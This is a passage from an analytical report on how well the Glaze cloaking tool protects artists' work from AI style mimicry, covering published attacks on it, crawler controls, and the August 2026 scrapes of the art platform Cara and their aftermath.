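The researchers also made the mimic's job easier in several ways:

| Condition | Raters who called the protection successful |
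|---|---|
| No Glaze | 4.6% |
| Glaze, all artists in the main test | 93.3% |
| Commercial mimicry service, current artists | 92.5% |
| Mimic uses a different feature extractor | over 90.2% |
| Mimic retrains the model to resist cloaks | over 88.7% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures glazed | 87.2% |
| Mimic degrades the pictures, then repairs the results | over 85.3% |

The result for artists with a quarter of their work glazed is the most relevant to Cara, where members could glaze only a limited number of images a day and many had unprotected work on other sites. It is encouraging, but many artists could not reach a quarter quickly. Someone with 100 pictures online who adds 25 glazed ones in a year has glazed only a fifth of the total. Shan and colleagues found that a little over 40 per cent of artists with work online expected to add pictures faster than that.

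A stronger setting did not help much in the basic test. Quadrupling the permitted change to the image raised the score from 93.3 to 96.1 per cent, and most artists would not accept that much change. But WebGlaze at first had trouble choosing strong enough settings, which suggests that these averages hid real differences between artists.

A ruined imitation also counted as a success for Glaze in these scores. When the researchers added noise to glazed pictures before training, the model learned to draw noisy pictures, and raters considered the artist protected. Counting such results as successes is reasonable for an artist worried about convincing copies, but it means that part of the protection depended on mimics having no good way to restore the quality.

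### How researchers got around the cloak

Several groups tried to defeat Glaze in the three months after its release in March 2023. Shan and colleagues tested the two most serious attempts and found that neither worked. One smoothed the pixels, and the other imitated a style from a single picture.

IMPRESS, a method presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2023, came out at about the time Cara introduced its Glaze option. It tries to remove the cloak from protected images before a mimic trains on them. Its developers shared their paper and code with the Glaze team, which objected to their methodology. The team was defending its own tool, so its objection is not independent. But it accepted the next attack, which makes it less likely that it was denying this one reflexively.

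Hönig and colleagues presented that attack in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024). They tested Glaze 1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The Glaze team acknowledges on its website that the paper's "noisy upscaler" method had significant results against all three. In 2023, Shan and colleagues had tried using an upscaler to repair imitations made from compressed pictures, and more than 85 per cent of raters still considered the artist protected. That result was weak evidence of how well Glaze would withstand a different use of an upscaler a year later.

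The Glaze team used the findings to produce version 2.1, which it describes as more resistant to the attack but does not claim is a complete fix. The update came too late for most pictures that ordinary Cara members had glazed. The attack became public in June 2024, after Cara had paused Glaze for community accounts on 29 May. Anything those members glazed before the pause almost certainly has an older cloak, unless they later replaced it.

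LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, raised a more basic problem. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), they found that Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur from picture to picture, which a model can learn to reconstruct and remove. This conflicts with the Glaze website, which says the cloak is hard to undo because it "changes and is different on each art piece". The two claims could both be partly true, since cloaks can differ in detail and still share a structure. But a shared structure would be enough for an attacker, and keeping Glaze's code closed would not hide it, because it appears in the finished pictures. The website's list of known attacks includes only IMPRESS and the noisy upscaler, not LightShed.

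*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) argued that a mimic might not need a specialised attack. It used two general image models, FLUX and GPT-4o, to clean protected pictures. In its style-mimicry experiment, the mimic had a small set of images, for example five, and three people compared each pair of resulting pictures for quality and fit to the prompt. The experiment tested Mist, so it does not measure how well Glaze 2.1 protects pictures. It still weakens the assumption that defeating a cloak takes an expert, and much of Glaze's practical value against hobbyists depends on that assumption.

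In November 2026, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* addressed the problem of predicting how well a particular artwork would be protected and tailoring the protection to it. Such a prediction would help artists on Cara, who could choose an intensity but had no independent way to tell whether it was enough for their style.

### Styles and pictures that Glaze cannot protect

Even without an attack, Glaze gives little or no protection when a base model can already imitate a style, because it works by disrupting fine-tuning. The Glaze team acknowledges this limit and gives impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime, such as the style of the game *Genshin Impact*, as examples. Cara members who draw in a common anime style get less protection than those with an unusual style, because a mimic can generate the anime style with an existing model without using the artist's portfolio.

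People had already downloaded much of established artists' work from ArtStation and DeviantArt before Glaze existed. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a mimic can train on those older pictures alone. But more than 81 per cent of the artists surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of that group were less concerned about someone copying an outdated style.

The developers also warn that a future method could expose pictures that are safe today. Scraping is therefore a long-term threat even to artists who glaze everything, because a stranger can keep a copy until such a method exists, and glazing the original again won't protect that copy.

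### Controls on crawlers

Liu et al. (2025) studied how well the available tools protect artists from AI crawlers, in a paper for the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Zhao, a co-author, also leads the Glaze Project. The study covers robots.txt files, NoAI tags and active blocking, in which a service between a website and its visitors blocks the crawlers it recognises.

According to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*, 96 per cent of the artists surveyed wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60 per cent were unfamiliar with robots.txt, the simplest of these protections. Two-thirds said they used Glaze. The more demanding tool was better known, which is a little surprising, though artists can run Glaze themselves, whereas robots.txt has to be placed on the website's server, normally by the platform's owner. Cara set up robots.txt and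 the tags for its members, so their exposure did not come from a lack of technical knowledge.

Sixty per cent of the artists had also cut back on what they shared online. This helps against both scraping and mimicry, but it hurts artists who find clients by showing their work. In the earlier survey by Shan and colleagues, 55 per cent of the artists who had reduced their online presence, or expected to, believed it would significantly affect their careers.

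Voelker and colleagues caution that few of these measures are designed to stop a determined, well-resourced scraper. The first person to copy Cara in bulk was determined, but he needed few resources and said the copying cost him less than $10.

### The scrapes of August 2026

Three different people scraped Cara within ten days, although some summaries attribute all three scrapes to the first person, who went by the nickname Heft. He announced his scrape on r/DefendingAIArt, a Reddit forum for supporters of AI art. The data appeared on 13 August and contained more than 12 million images. PetaPixel reported that he called it a "fun project" and put the total at just over 12 terabytes. That is about a megabyte per image, which suggests he took reasonably detailed files and not just thumbnails. Zhang put her additional server fees at "a few thousand dollars", hundreds of times what he said he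 had spent on the scrape.

Heft had thought it acceptable to use the images for AI development. Zhang objected that even open-source projects have licences that people respect, and that Cara's users had never agreed to this use. Heft later apologised and took the data down. Zhang told Nanda that Heft had not realised how hurt people would be.

A second scraper copied the idea. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), drawing on Cara's published timeline, reports in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* that this person collected about 9 million image addresses on 15 August. They had no scraping experience and used generative AI tools to do it. The dataset went up on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Cara contacted the scraper and Hugging Face but could not get the dataset removed.

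Nanda described the second dataset as images, but Hugging Face told Forbes that it held no copies of Cara's art, only links to publicly available works. A host can more easily deny responsibility for files it does not store, which could make a takedown request harder. The distinction matters less to the artists, because developers can still download the linked pictures, as they did when they trained image generators on LAION-5B, which is also a list of links. Cara keeps some control, since a link stops working if the site removes the file or changes its address. Until then, anyone who downloads the whole set makes Cara serve millions of files, and Zhang pays for it.

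The third scrape, on 22 August, was much smaller, at about 123,000 images, but it also took names, locations, comments and written posts. Someone could use that information to identify or bother people even without training a model, and cloaking artworks does not protect that information.

### Where the pictures went

There is no public count of how many of the 12 million images were glazed. The share that went through Cara's own feature is probably small. If each of the about 40,000 people who had accounts before the rush of 2024 had glazed 30 pictures, the total would be 1.2 million, a tenth of what Heft took. The real figure could be higher, because portfolio accounts kept access after the pause and other members could glaze their work elsewhere before posting it. But most of Cara's 1.5 million members joined after the pause and may never have had access to Cara's feature.

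There is also no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on the scraped pictures. As 林 points out, finding a work in a dataset does not prove that a developer used it. Heft's deletion does not rule out training, however, because others might already have made copies.

Heft built a tool that let Cara's users check whether the second scraper had taken their images. He and Zhang then began work on a larger tool, Lantern, to help artists find out whether their work had been scraped and where it ended up. Cara lists it as an open-source project in development. On 1 September 2026, 林 reported that Lantern still had no release date, detection rate or list of datasets it would search. Lantern could give artists evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit, but it would not remove anything, and it presumably could not search private collections.

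Zhang also started a fund for legal advice and action against the scrapers, which had raised US$70,000 by 25 August. Cara's terms forbid unauthorised scraping, but Nanda notes that collecting public data for AI training is not clearly illegal in the United States. In Singapore, guidelines issued that July allow organisations developing generative AI to scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but the organisations should make a careful assessment if the data is behind a barrier such as a paywall or registration.

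In 2024, Zhang won a copyright case against a Luxembourg painter who had based a prize-winning work on one of her photographs. The court in that case could compare the two pictures. An artist suing a scraper would have to prove that the copying itself was unlawful, possibly without any AI-generated picture to show.

### Did Cara promise too much?

Some members of r/DefendingAIArt thought the scrape showed that Cara had misled its users. One called Cara's promise of protection "meaningless" and said it gave artists a false sense of security, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). That user also argued that bots can see any image people can see. Others in the forum condemned the scrape as disrespectful and objected to the idea that all AI supporters approved of it.

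Zhang compared the criticism to blaming a shop for a break-in. "A door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate," she wrote. She also complained that people expected her to have sophisticated defences when she had done the best she could for four years. Her comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks weak security excused the scraper, but it doesn't address the complaint that artists had a false sense of security when they uploaded their work.

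Cara's own documents described the limits of its protection more carefully than much of its publicity did. Its FAQ acknowledged the limits of NoAI tags, and its guidance after the scrapes stated that no method could guarantee the safety of public work. PetaPixel announced the Glaze integration in 2023 with a headline promising "Protection Against AI Scraping", although the article's first sentence correctly gave the purpose as protection from style mimicry. An artist who read only the headline could easily have expected Glaze to stop scrapers from collecting their pictures.

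Cara could have made bulk copying harder by showing pictures only to logged-in users. That might also have strengthened its position under rules like Singapore's, which treat registration as a possible barrier. But anyone, including a scraper, can open a free account, and a login page would have deterred some of the art directors Cara's members wanted to reach.
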